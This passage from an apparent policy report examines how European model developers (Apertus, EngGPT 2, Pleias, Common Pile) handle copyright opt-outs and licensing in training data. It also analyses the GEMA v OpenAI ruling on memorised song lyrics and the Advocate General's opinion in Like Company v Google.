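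The filter takes little compute because it needs only a list of domains and the web address of each document, whereas a quality filter has to process the text itself. Other developers can reuse Swiss AI's *robots-txt* (2025), a public collection that contains the lists of blocked domains, a set of robots.txt files with about 792,000 entries, and labels showing which FineWeb documents pass the filter.

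### How much text the filter removes

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the filter removes about 8% of English tokens and 4% of tokens in other languages. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, shrank from 4.9 trillion to 4.5 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-2 from 47 trillion to 45 trillion. Most of the tokens lost from FineWeb-2 were in the large European languages.

A corpus of 10 trillion tokens with the same language split as Apertus would have 6 trillion in English and 4 trillion in other languages. The filter would remove 8% of the English tokens (0.48 trillion) and 4% of the others (0.16 trillion), for a total of 0.64 trillion, or 6.4% of the corpus. A developer that wanted 10 trillion tokens after filtering would have to start with about 10.7 trillion.

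Losses of this size need not shorten the training, because the developers of Apertus had about 8.6 trillion tokens available in the first stage and used 5 trillion. Which text disappears matters more. Fan and colleagues found that the sites losing the most documents were mainly about news, science and technology, or health. Yet they also found that the proportions of topics and formats across the whole of FineWeb-Edu barely changed. The share of news articles and science and technology pages fell a little, and the share of personal blogs rose.

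### What opt-outs cost in performance

Fan and colleagues also measured whether a model trained without the opted-out sites performs worse. They call the difference in test scores the data compliance gap. In their main experiment, they trained small models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They trained one on data from the full FineWeb-Edu and another on data from the filtered version, keeping everything else the same.

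On ten common tests of language and general knowledge, the model trained on filtered data averaged 42.8%, nearly the same as the 42.5% for the model trained on all the data. The difference comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the model trained on all the data would lead by 0.3 points.

The researchers then simulated a future in which all news publishers opt out. They removed 1,158 news sites from the filtered data, which reduced the number of tokens by another 4%. The average score did not fall (it was 42.6%), and neither did scores on questions about politics and recent changes in the world. Fan and colleagues think this is because other websites republish the articles or report the same facts.

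However, these tests could easily miss a real loss of knowledge. The models scored 32% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, they did no better than guessing. Models that have learned so few facts can't lose many when some of their sources are removed. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models memorise more and might show a larger gap.

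A more detailed test of factual knowledge found some differences. The model trained on filtered data was worse at facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and at spotting statements altered to mislead. It also scored 27.5% on questions about *New York Times* articles, against 28.9% for the other model, but with 1,000 questions this difference could easily be due to chance.

For specialist fields, the researchers used a design that needed less compute. They trained a model on filtered data only, then added back the opted-out sites from one field in the last phase of training. The results below are from the longer of two runs, which used 1.7 trillion tokens in total.

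| Field put back | Test | Filtered data only | With opted-out sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Reuters-QA | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| Medicine | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Medicine | Public health and science facts | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| Mathematics and science | SciQ (school and introductory college science) | 90.0% | 90.0% |

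Adding back the medical sites raised the scores on both medical tests, and Fan and colleagues consider medicine the only field with a consistent effect. The news sites raised the score on changing facts but not the one on Reuters-QA. In the shorter run, with 100 billion tokens, they raised the score on changing facts again, but the medical sites raised it just as much, so the gain may have little to do with news. Medicine is also the field in which the opted-out sites hold the most text. Among the 50 sites with the largest losses, the medical ones account for about 10 billion tokens and the news sites for about 1 billion. The evidence for a medical gap is still fairly weak, because in the shorter run the PubMedQA score fell slightly, from 57.4% to 57.0%, when the medical sites returned. One of the medical sites belongs to BioMed Central, an open-access publisher, so a developer could probably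 still obtain many of its articles under an open licence.

The experiments do not measure how much performance a model would lose to opt-outs if its provider were running out of data. Every model in a comparison was trained on the same number of tokens, so other text replaced the pages that the filter removed. The experiments also used mostly English educational text. Replacements would be harder to find in a language with little text online.

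### Apertus against other models

Nobody has trained a second Apertus with the opted-out sites included, so the effect on a 70-billion-parameter model is unknown. Its test results can only show whether a model that respects later opt-outs can keep up with others of its time. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared it with fully open models, whose developers also publish the data and code, and with models whose developers publish only the parameters. These are average scores before fine-tuning:

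| Model | Fully open | Language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Yes | 65.8% | 56.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Yes | 64.0% | 51.6% |
| EuroLLM 9B | Yes | 62.8% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 64.4% | 58.6% |
| Apertus 70B | Yes | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Yes | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 69.8% | 72.5% |

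The small Apertus model did well for its size. The large 70B model matched its competitors in language understanding but did worse on factual knowledge, where even OLMo 2, with less than half as many parameters, scored higher. Missing sources could explain part of this gap, because a larger model can learn more of what they contain. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the model. The developers thought they had set it too low for the 70B model, and later tests supported this.

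After fine-tuning, both models were comparatively weak in mathematics and coding. Unlike Apertus, most of the competitors had also gone through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that improves these skills.

Version 1.5, released in July 2026, makes it less likely that opt-outs were the main problem. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers kept the same opt-out rule and continued training the first models, with 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one. They added images and audio, and put much more mathematics and code into the final stage. The average score for reasoning, mathematics and code, measured before fine-tuning, rose from 34.0% to 53.1% for the small model and from 42.6% to 58.3% for the large one. The score for factual knowledge, on a different set of tests from the one in the table, hardly changed for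 the small model and rose from 44.4% to 47.3% for the large one.

Apertus still scored far below the best models. Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, scored 82.8% in reasoning, mathematics and code and 67.7% in factual knowledge. According to CSCS (2026), Apertus is not meant to compete with the frontier models of private companies. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how much the same filter would lower the performance of models from a company such as OpenAI or Google.

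### Extending the filter to images

Images were harder to filter than text because a dataset may record the address of the image file but not of the page where it appeared, and the file is often on a hosting service unconnected to the owner. Xu and colleagues did not apply the filter to such datasets and reported that doing so was technically impossible. Swiss AI therefore promises on the download page for *Apertus v1.5 8B* to respect later opt-outs only "where possible".

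One large collection, MINT-1T, does keep the page addresses. The developers applied their existing list of blocked domains to it, which removed about 2% of the content. They also considered keeping only content from domains whose robots.txt they had checked, which would have removed about 96%. Most of what they kept therefore came from domains they had not checked, and the true share of opt-outs is probably well above 2%. The problem is smaller for text, because the original lists were built from the domains with the most text.

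### Copies on other websites

The filter works by domain, so it misses copies of the same work on other sites. Fan and colleagues measured this by searching FineWeb-Edu for documents that share a run of 50 words or word parts with pages from three opted-out sites. For the *New York Times*, filtering reduced the share of matching documents from 0.354% to 0.267%, or by about a quarter. The share fell by about a third for Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and by less than a tenth for the medical news site Medical Xpress.

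Some of these matches are text that the opted-out site does not own. Medical Xpress republishes university press releases that other sites also publish, and some of the Stack Exchange matches are quotations from Edgar Allan Poe. But the researchers also found whole *New York Times* articles on personal blogs that do not block crawlers.

A developer could search for near-copies of the removed pages with the methods it already uses for deduplication. This would catch the blogs, but it would also remove lawful quotations and articles that a news agency had sold to several newspapers, some of which may not have opted out. The developer would need a rule for deciding whose opt-out counts, and robots.txt does not contain that information.

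### Websites that closed or changed hands

The filter applies a robots.txt file from 2025 to a page from 2013, and the domain may have a new owner by then. If a magazine closed and a shop bought its domain, the shop's file determines whether the magazine's articles are removed, even though buying a domain does not normally include the copyright in everything that once appeared there. The filter may therefore delete articles whose publisher never objected, or keep articles whose publisher did object.

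Sites that have gone offline cause a similar problem. A publisher that blocked AI crawlers in 2023 and closed in 2024 had no robots.txt file in January 2025, so the filter treats it as if it had never opted out. Developers could reduce both errors by checking archived copies of robots.txt, as Fan and colleagues did for the top sites. They could then respect an opt-out from any date, or at least notice when a domain had changed owners. Checking archives for a million domains would take far more work than sending one request to each site.

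### Opt-outs after January 2025

A retroactive filter misses opt-outs made after its list was compiled. Xu and colleagues write that if an owner opts out "this year", they also exclude earlier crawls of the page. But the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that version 1.5 used the same robots.txt list as the first version. That list was about 15 months older than version 1.5's newest data, which dates from April 2026.

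If a newspaper blocked GPTBot in July 2025 but not Common Crawl, Apertus 1.5 could still learn from its 2013–2024 articles, and Common Crawl could keep collecting new ones. The developers could fix this by fetching the robots.txt files again before each release. The new list should also cover newer opt-out formats, such as Cloudflare's Content Signals, because a search for blocked crawler names would miss them.

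Updating the list of opted-out websites does not remove their influence on a model that was already trained on them. Swiss AI responds to deletion requests by updating its data filters and publishing new model weights (parameters) at least twice a year, and it advises users to download them every six months. But version 1.5 started from the weights of version 1.0, so text from a website removed only for version 1.5 would still have influenced it through version 1.0. Reliably removing that influence would require training from scratch.

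### Does the law require retroactive removal?

Article 4 of the Copyright Directive sets no deadline for opting out of text and data mining. A provider can argue that a new opt-out affects only future copying, because the directive lets providers keep lawful copies for as long as the mining requires. That permission would be of little use if a copyright owner could withdraw it at any time.

Rightsholders can reasonably reply that training involves more than keeping an old copy. A developer copies the text again when it downloads, filters and prepares a dataset, and each new copy needs a legal basis. This argument is strongest against a provider that downloads an old Common Crawl snapshot after the owner has opted out, because the provider has no earlier copy of its own and it is doubtful that it can rely on Common Crawl's. On the rightsholders' view, the Apertus filter does roughly what the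 law requires of anyone using old archives, while on the provider's view it goes well beyond the law.

The Hamburg ruling in *Kneschke v LAION* does not settle whether opt-outs made after crawling must be respected, because the ban in that case was already on the agency's website when LAION downloaded the picture. The Commission's documents focus on the time of collection. Measure 1.3 of the Code applies to crawling, and the template for the public summary has a place for providers to describe what they did to respect opt-outs "before and during data collection".

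Hernández-Cano and colleagues give consent and the risk of legal violations as reasons for the filter. As information about opt-outs improves, other providers may find it harder to ignore those made after a crawl. Common Crawl now alerts its users to material that owners have asked it to exclude, because many users did not know about the legal notices it had received. A provider that trains on such material after the alert could hardly claim not to know of the objection.

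## EngGPT 2 and Pleias: reused datasets and openly licensed corpora

The Apertus developers reused old web data and looked up which websites had opted out since the crawl. Two other European developers found different ways to justify training on text they had not crawled. Engineering Group, an Italian IT company, took datasets that others had cleaned and added a filter for text that looked copyrighted. Pleias, a French company, built a corpus from works whose copyright has expired or whose owners let anyone reuse them.

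### What EngGPT 2 reuses

Engineering Group released EngGPT 2 in March 2026, with 16 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 3 billion for each token. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) puts the training cost at about €500,000. A developer with that budget has good reason not to build its own crawler and cleaning pipeline.

The shares reported for each training stage imply that about 77% of EngGPT 2's 2.5 trillion pre-training tokens came from four collections derived from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-2, FineMath and FinePDFs. Another 14% was synthetic text from Nvidia, and 9% was code from the StarCoderData dataset.

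The developers treat EngGPT 2 as a general-purpose AI model under the Act. But they estimate its training compute at 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, a little over half the threshold for such models in the Commission's guidelines, so they may have taken on duties that do not apply to them.

All four web collections carry the ODC-By licence, which allows commercial use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) points out that this licence covers the collection but not the individual documents in it. A newspaper whose articles ended up in FineWeb-2 has not thereby agreed to their use, so Engineering still needs to rely on the text and data mining exception or get the newspaper's permission.

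### The copyright filter

An appendix to the EngGPT 2 report describes two layers of filtering. The dataset makers had already applied the first, which removes duplicates and boilerplate and identifies the language. None of these steps concerns who owns a text. StarCoderData is an exception, because its makers kept only permissively licensed code and removed the work of programmers who had opted out by 9 February 2023, three years before the release of EngGPT 2.

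Engineering added the second layer, which looks for signs of professional publishing:

| Signal | What the filter looks for |
|---|---|
| Website | Domains of news outlets, broadcasters and academic, legal and literary publishers, such as nature.com, bbc.co.uk and mondadori.it |
| Editorial patterns | Chapter headings, prefaces, tables of contents, formal article headings, page numbers |
| Legal text | Copyright and trademark symbols, "All rights reserved", licence statements |
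| Identifiers | ISBN and DOI numbers, which mark books and academic papers |

The filter combines these signals into a risk score and removes records above a threshold. At least one signal appeared in 23.74% of records. A threshold of 0.3 would exclude 18.8% of the corpus, and a threshold of 0.4 would exclude 5.9%. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report both figures in the appendix but do not state which threshold they used for training, so the amount they removed is uncertain by a factor of about three.

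The developers' treatment of listed websites is also unclear. According to one passage, they removed every page from a listed domain, but according to another, a listed domain only adds to the score. News sites alone accounted for 7.88% of records, apparently of the whole corpus. The 0.4 threshold removes a smaller share, so some pages from listed news sites must have stayed in at that threshold unless the developers removed them separately.

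A larger problem is that signs of professional publishing don't reliably show whether a text is under copyright, which arises automatically when someone writes an original text. A hobbyist's blog post is as protected as a newspaper article, but the filter will usually keep the post. The filter also removes text that Engineering could lawfully use, such as open-access papers on nature.com. Even a Creative Commons notice may count against a page, because licence statements are among the signals the filter uses.

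The developers do not describe checking robots.txt or any other machine-readable opt-out, although Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to identify and respect opt-outs. The filter excludes a listed newspaper whether or not it has opted out, and it can keep a forum that blocks every AI crawler. Apertus instead removed sites that had opted out and kept professional publishers that had not.

The appendix gives an email address for later opt-outs. Rightsholders can write to it, and Engineering promises to exclude their data from future versions of the model. This only helps rightsholders who already suspect that the company used their work, and it does not change the released model.

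The evidence that the filter works is the percentages above, which show only how many records it flagged. The appendix contains no test of whether it flagged the right ones. Labelling a few hundred kept and removed records by hand would have given a rough error rate. The appendix also omits the full list of domains and the weight of each signal, so outsiders cannot run the test themselves from the description.

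### What the Code requires for data from others

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) would have required even less, because its commitments on crawling do not cover third-party datasets. Measure I.2.4 of the earlier *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), published in March 2025, would have committed signatories to making "reasonable efforts" to find out whether the crawlers behind a third-party dataset had obeyed robots.txt. Signatories could have read the collector's website or asked the collector, and would not have had to check individual works.

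The final text of July 2025 has no such measure. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chair had told participants that the drafters might drop the measure because every stakeholder group had criticised it.

The deleted measure was weak and would have changed little for models like EngGPT 2. A provider could have met it by confirming that Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, but that check would not detect opt-outs made after the crawl. The measure would have mattered more for obscure datasets whose makers never explained how they collected the data.

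COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, had already objected to the third draft's focus on crawling. In *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?*, it cites Meta, which used the file-sharing system BitTorrent to download large collections of books, many of them pirated. The commitment to avoid piracy sites would not have covered these downloads, because BitTorrent is not web crawling. COMMUNIA argues that Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with copyright law however a provider obtains its data. The wording of the Act supports this reading, and the objection applies more strongly to the final Code, which also dropped Measure I.2.4.

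### Proposals for stronger filters

Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, propose a filter with more layers than Engineering's. It would work as follows:

1. Developers pay websites for access, after checking that the site owns what it sells.
2. Software compares images and videos with digital fingerprints of known works. These fingerprints still match after cropping or compression.
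3. A language tool flags the names of authors, publications and publishers in text.
4. A trained classifier separates copyrighted text from public-domain text.
5. Developers record where the data came from, so that rightsholders can audit it.
6. Software checks what remains against copyright databases, which someone keeps up to date.

This design is untested, and Kyrychenko and colleagues acknowledge that its parts have limits. A text can mention the *New York Times* without containing any of its articles, and copyright databases are incomplete and differ between countries.

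The classifier in the fourth step is the least convincing part. Kyrychenko and colleagues model it on a filter Anthropic built to remove information about weapons of mass destruction. That filter reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean it found all the harmful text and flagged nothing else. But a classifier can recognise instructions for making a weapon from their content, while copyright depends on when the author died and what permission the owner gave. Two similar blog posts can have different licences, and no classifier could identify those licences from the text alone. Kyrychenko and colleagues accept that adapting the method would take substantial research.

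Their criticism of the Code applies to EngGPT 2. A provider describes its filtering in its documentation, but the Code does not require an independent audit to check whether the filter ran or worked.

### How Pleias assembled Common Corpus

Pleias avoids guessing at copyright from the look of a text by starting with sources whose legal status someone has recorded. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, describe the result, which contains 517 million documents and about 2 trillion tokens:

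| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | 886 | Old books and newspapers |
| Open Government | 407 | Patent documents, laws, court decisions, company filings |
| Open Code | 283 | Software under permissive licences |
| Open Science | 281 | Open-access papers and theses |
| Open Web | 73 | Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts |
| Open Semantic | 68 | Facts from the database Wikidata, written out as text |

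Much of the old text came from bulk downloads from national libraries, and about 2 million books came from the Internet Archive. Libraries produce such text by scanning pages and running character recognition, which makes many errors in old print. Pleias trained models to find and correct these errors.

An open licence covers only copyright, so the GDPR still applies to text that names living people. Pleias replaced phone numbers, email addresses and similar details with invented ones. Its improved tool recognised about 85% of the texts that contained phone numbers, so some real numbers probably remain.

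Other developers now rely on this work. Pleias (2026) reports more than 700,000 downloads and lists Nvidia and Anthropic among the users, so a mistake about a licence could spread to many models.

### How reliable the licences are

For old books and newspapers, Pleias relied on established libraries where it could and applied its own rules elsewhere. A work by a non-American author qualifies 70 years after the author's death, which Pleias looked up in Wikidata. A work by an American author qualifies 95 years after publication. If the author is unknown, the work must date from before 1884, which allows for 70 years of further life and 70 years of protection. (The published rule reads "after 1884", evidently a slip, because the notes on the individual datasets give the opposite.)

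These rules are cautious, but some of the library collections contain much newer material. Langlais and colleagues describe a German newspaper collection that runs to 1957 and a European one that runs to 1990. Under EU law, an original article first published in 1957 is normally protected until at least the end of 2027. Unless Pleias removed the later issues, some of this text is probably still in copyright.

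For scientific papers, Pleias mainly used OpenAlex, a catalogue that records each paper's licence, and kept only papers in the public domain or under one of two Creative Commons licences. OpenAlex supplied 192 billion tokens, about two thirds of the science collection. Kandpal and colleagues excluded OpenAlex from their own corpus because its licence data is inaccurate. They call the wider problem licence laundering, where someone who does not own a work republishes it under an open licence and later users trust that licence.

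Their corpus, the Common Pile, comes from a project led by the non-profit research group EleutherAI with several universities and companies. It contains 8 terabytes of mostly English text and code from 30 sources. The team accepted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. For YouTube, where anyone can put an open licence on someone else's video, they chose more than 2,000 channels by hand. For web pages, they searched Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices and then manually checked the 1,000 largest domains, because such a notice may cover only one photograph on a page.

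Kandpal and colleagues also criticise Common Corpus for not keeping the licence of every document. Langlais and colleagues say they recorded it for the vast majority. But in their own figures, the ten most common licence labels cover 1.75 trillion of the 2 trillion tokens, and the tenth covers only 1.9 billion. Since no other licence would cover more than that, it would take more than 130 further licences to account for the remaining 250 billion tokens. Many of the remaining documents therefore probably have no specific label.

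Even a correct licence can come with conditions. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that most open-source code licences and Wikipedia's licence require users to credit authors. A dataset can meet this requirement by listing its sources, but Kandpal and colleagues point out that tracing a model's answer to specific documents is an unsolved research problem.

Licences and opt-outs can also conflict. The Apertus researchers counted Stack Exchange among the sites that had opted out, but both open corpora include it because its users publish their answers under a Creative Commons licence. A provider that relies on that licence must meet its conditions but does not need the text and data mining exception, so the site's robots.txt should not matter for text the provider obtained elsewhere.

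### Old text and missing languages

Open Culture makes up 44% of Common Corpus, and much of it is more than a century old. Such text contains nothing about recent events and often expresses views that readers would now find offensive, so Pleias trained a classifier to filter out the most offensive text. Openly licensed text can also be recent. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, and books from before 1929 make up only about 1% of its training mixture.

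Gaps in language coverage are harder to fill. English accounts for 48% of Common Corpus, French for 14% and German for 6%. The corpus has more Latin (36 billion tokens) than Italian (25 billion), and only 2.4 billion tokens of Croatian. Engineering trained EngGPT 2 on roughly 470 billion tokens of Italian web pages and PDF documents, about 19 times the amount of Italian in Common Corpus. The two projects count tokens differently and Engineering may have repeated some text, but a company that wants a strong Italian model could hardly rely on Common Corpus alone.

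### How models trained on open text perform

Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from different datasets. The model trained on FineWeb averaged 43.7% on seven tests, compared with 40.8% for the filtered Common Pile and 37.6% for Common Corpus. The tests were in English, which puts Common Corpus at a disadvantage. Using only open text appears to lower scores more than respecting opt-outs, which made almost no difference to the average score in the Apertus experiments.

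The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. They compared them with older models of the same size and number of training tokens, and with the newer Qwen3. Two of their 11 tests measure coding, so the last column below gives the average of the other nine:

| Model | Training tokens | All 11 tests | Without coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7% | 58.9% |
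| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4% | 59.9% |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4% | 60.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3% | 69.1% |

Comma's lead over the Llama models comes entirely from coding, for which openly licensed data is plentiful. Its largest loss was on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, where the first Comma model scored 62.6% and LLaMA 76.2%. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport. People rarely put an open licence on such pages.

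The gap to Qwen3 has more to do with the quantity of data. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while the filtered Common Pile holds only about 460 billion. The team therefore repeated many sources six times to reach 1 trillion tokens and some of them up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion.

Pleias trained two smaller models on Common Corpus. The larger of the two, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 79.7% on a test of grammar in many languages, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B (79.9%). On two tests of everyday reasoning, it scored 52.6% and 54.1%, while Gemma scored 59.4% and 59.3%. Both tests offer two answers per question, so guessing would give 50%. Langlais and colleagues call their models comparable to others of their size, but these results support that only for grammar.

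They acknowledge that Common Corpus alone is large enough only for small models. By the usual rule of thumb, training the second Comma model took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, and training the larger Pleias model took less than half as much. Both amounts are below the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, so these experiments cannot show whether open text would be enough for the large models that the Act mainly targets.

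### Synthetic text and the models that write it

Pleias has since turned to synthetic data to get around the shortage. Pleias' *Baguettotron* describes a model of the same name with 321 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens of a synthetic dataset called SYNTH. Pleias reports that the model comes close to a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on tests of knowledge, mathematics and retrieval, and clearly beats a Gemma model of similar size. If that Qwen model is Qwen3 0.6B, it was trained on 180 times as many tokens. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found detailed documentation of the dataset but no training code, so outsiders can examine the data more easily than they can repeat the training.

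The token count excludes the training data of the models that wrote SYNTH. Pleias used smaller, specially trained models and gave them Wikipedia articles as source material so that readers can trace the facts. The company argues in *SYNTH* that the data is safe to release in most jurisdictions because the sources are openly licensed and the models' terms do not restrict the use of their output.

Willison objected to this approach when Pleias released its first models, which also used more than 30 billion words of synthetic text. He argued that if the models that generated this text had been trained on unlicensed work, the result could be "a form of copyright laundering". Kandpal and colleagues excluded such text from the Common Pile because the law on it is unsettled.

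Pleias's argument deals with only part of this objection. A model's owner can waive its own claims to the output but cannot give permission on behalf of the authors whose work the model learned from. If the model reproduces a passage from a protected book, the passage is still protected in the new dataset. Basing the output on a Wikipedia article makes such copying less likely but does not rule it out.

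The same question arises for EngGPT 2, since Qwen and DeepSeek models generated the synthetic part of its training data. Nvidia's terms also require anyone who distributes a model trained on this data to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licence conditions. Common Corpus is less affected. Pleias built its tool for correcting scanning errors on Meta's Llama 3, and the tool rewrites the text on badly damaged pages instead of just correcting it. A developer could avoid most of the problem by generating text with a model such as Comma, which was trained only on open sources, but the text would be worse.

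## GEMA v OpenAI and Like Company v Google: memorised text and the scope of the copyright exception

Most providers train on web text that has no open licence, so they depend on the text and data mining exception. The scope of that exception is disputed even where nobody has opted out. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled that it does not cover memorised song lyrics. A year later, in a case about news articles and Google's chatbot, an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded that it generally does cover training.

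### The song lyrics in GPT-4

GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* names Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" among them. GEMA argued that the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT passed them on to users, both without a licence.

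The evidence came from short conversations with the chatbot. In lecture slides on the case, Förster (2026) gives examples of the prompts. One told ChatGPT that it was an expert on song lyrics, and another asked for the text of a named song. The chatbot returned the lyrics word for word or almost word for word. According to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), the court compared these answers with the originals and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

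According to the headnotes to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), comparing a work with the answer to a simple prompt can establish memorisation. Rightsholders therefore don't need access to the model's parameters. The simplicity of the prompt matters because if GEMA had pasted in half a song and asked for the rest, OpenAI could have argued that the user had supplied much of the text.

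According to the law firm CMS, OpenAI raised four main defences. It argued that its models learned statistical patterns and did not store particular texts, and that users were responsible for any infringement because their prompts caused the outputs. It also argued that the text and data mining exception covered any copying that did occur, and that rightsholders who put lyrics online had implicitly consented to this use.

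The court rejected all four on 11 November 2025. It largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports. GEMA lost only on a side issue, its claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

### Why the court treated the model as a copy

EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", including indirect reproduction. The Munich judges applied this definition to the model itself. In their view, its parameters physically fix the lyrics, which a user can make perceptible by entering a prompt. They considered it irrelevant that the parameters are numbers from which the model calculates probabilities.

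A comparison with compressed music files supports this reasoning. A compressed file looks nothing like the song, but it counts as a copy because software can recover the song from it. The comparison is imperfect because a music player recovers the whole song, while a language model can recover only a small part of its training data. On the court's approach, a model is therefore a copy only of the works it can reproduce, not of everything used to train it.

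In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, the lawyer Jakub Wyczik (2025) rejects the approach altogether, arguing that the law is mistaking AI training for copying. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the English judge found that the model did not store the photographs, while the Munich judges were convinced that GPT-4 contained the lyrics.

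The Munich court divided the use of the lyrics into three phases: building the dataset, training the model and using it. It accepted that the exception covers copying in the first phase, for example when a developer converts a work to another format or loads it into memory. Such copies serve only the later analysis, so they do not compete with the work. But text and data mining means extracting information from works, and in the court's view, training extracts more than information when the model retains whole lyrics.

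The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy because, even if lawmakers did not foresee memorisation when they wrote it in 2019, extending it would leave authors to bear a risk that only the developers can control. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* notes that the court also rejected consent as a justification. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because OpenAI had selected the training data and built the models, and the users' prompts were simple.

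The scope of the ruling is open to interpretation. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the exception did not apply to the training process itself. If that held for all training, commercial developers would need a licence for almost every protected work they use. A narrower reading fits the court's reasoning better, because the court objected to the lyrics that remained in the model. On that reading, training is lawful to the extent that the model learns from a work without retaining it.

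The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists OpenAI's appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court of Munich, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de, confirms that it was still pending on 31 July 2026. That day, GEMA won most of a second case, against the AI music company Suno, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno denied directly copying the works but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. This judgment was not final either. Because it came from the same specialist chamber as the first, it adds little independent support for the chamber's view of the law.

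### Like Company v Google

Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news websites, sued Google in Hungary. It alleged that Google had trained its Gemini models on the sites' articles and that the Gemini chatbot had reproduced them for users between June 2023 and May 2024. One of the disputed answers summarised an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton.

Gemini uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetching current web pages and writing its answer from them. An answer can therefore contain an article's wording even if the article was never in the training data. In the Munich case, by contrast, the lyrics came from the model's parameters.

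The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The case was the first on generative AI to reach the Court. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, called the facts murky and urged the Court to be cautious because its answers could have wide effects.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An advocate general is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide. The opinions do not bind the Court, but it often follows them. The Court had not given judgment by early December 2026.

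The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, for two reasons. First, nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Second, Like Company relies on a special right of press publishers that protects their publications only against online use by internet services, and in Szpunar's view, training a language model is not online use.

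Article 4 of the Copyright Directive weakens the second reason, because it lists the press publishers' right among the rights to which the text and data mining exception applies. Lawmakers would hardly have included that right if mining could never infringe it. Szpunar could still be right if other kinds of mining count as online use and training does not. If the Court agrees with him, publishers that object to training will have to rely on the ordinary copyright in their articles, which they may have to acquire from the journalists.

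### Szpunar's provisional answers on training

Szpunar discusses training anyway to help the Court, but warns that some of his views are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. He finds that training on protected works involves acts of reproduction, so he does not accept that a developer merely "reads" the works as a person would. The developer therefore needs permission or an exception.

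He concludes that the exception generally permits this use. The directive's broad definition of text and data mining supports this conclusion, because the patterns and correlations it mentions are only examples of the information that mining may generate. He also considers the directive's context and purpose.

EU copyright exceptions must also pass the three-step test. They may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's interests. Szpunar finds that the exception passes all three steps when developers use it for training. Rightsholders will probably contest the second step most, since some now sell licences for AI training and regard such sales as a normal way to exploit their works.

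According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar also interprets the exception's two conditions. In his view, access is not lawful if developers take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or circumvent technical barriers. He would accept even a reservation in a website's terms of use as an opt-out if current crawlers can reliably process it. He refers rightsholders who want to find out whether a developer has complied to the public summary, but it will often be too general to help them.

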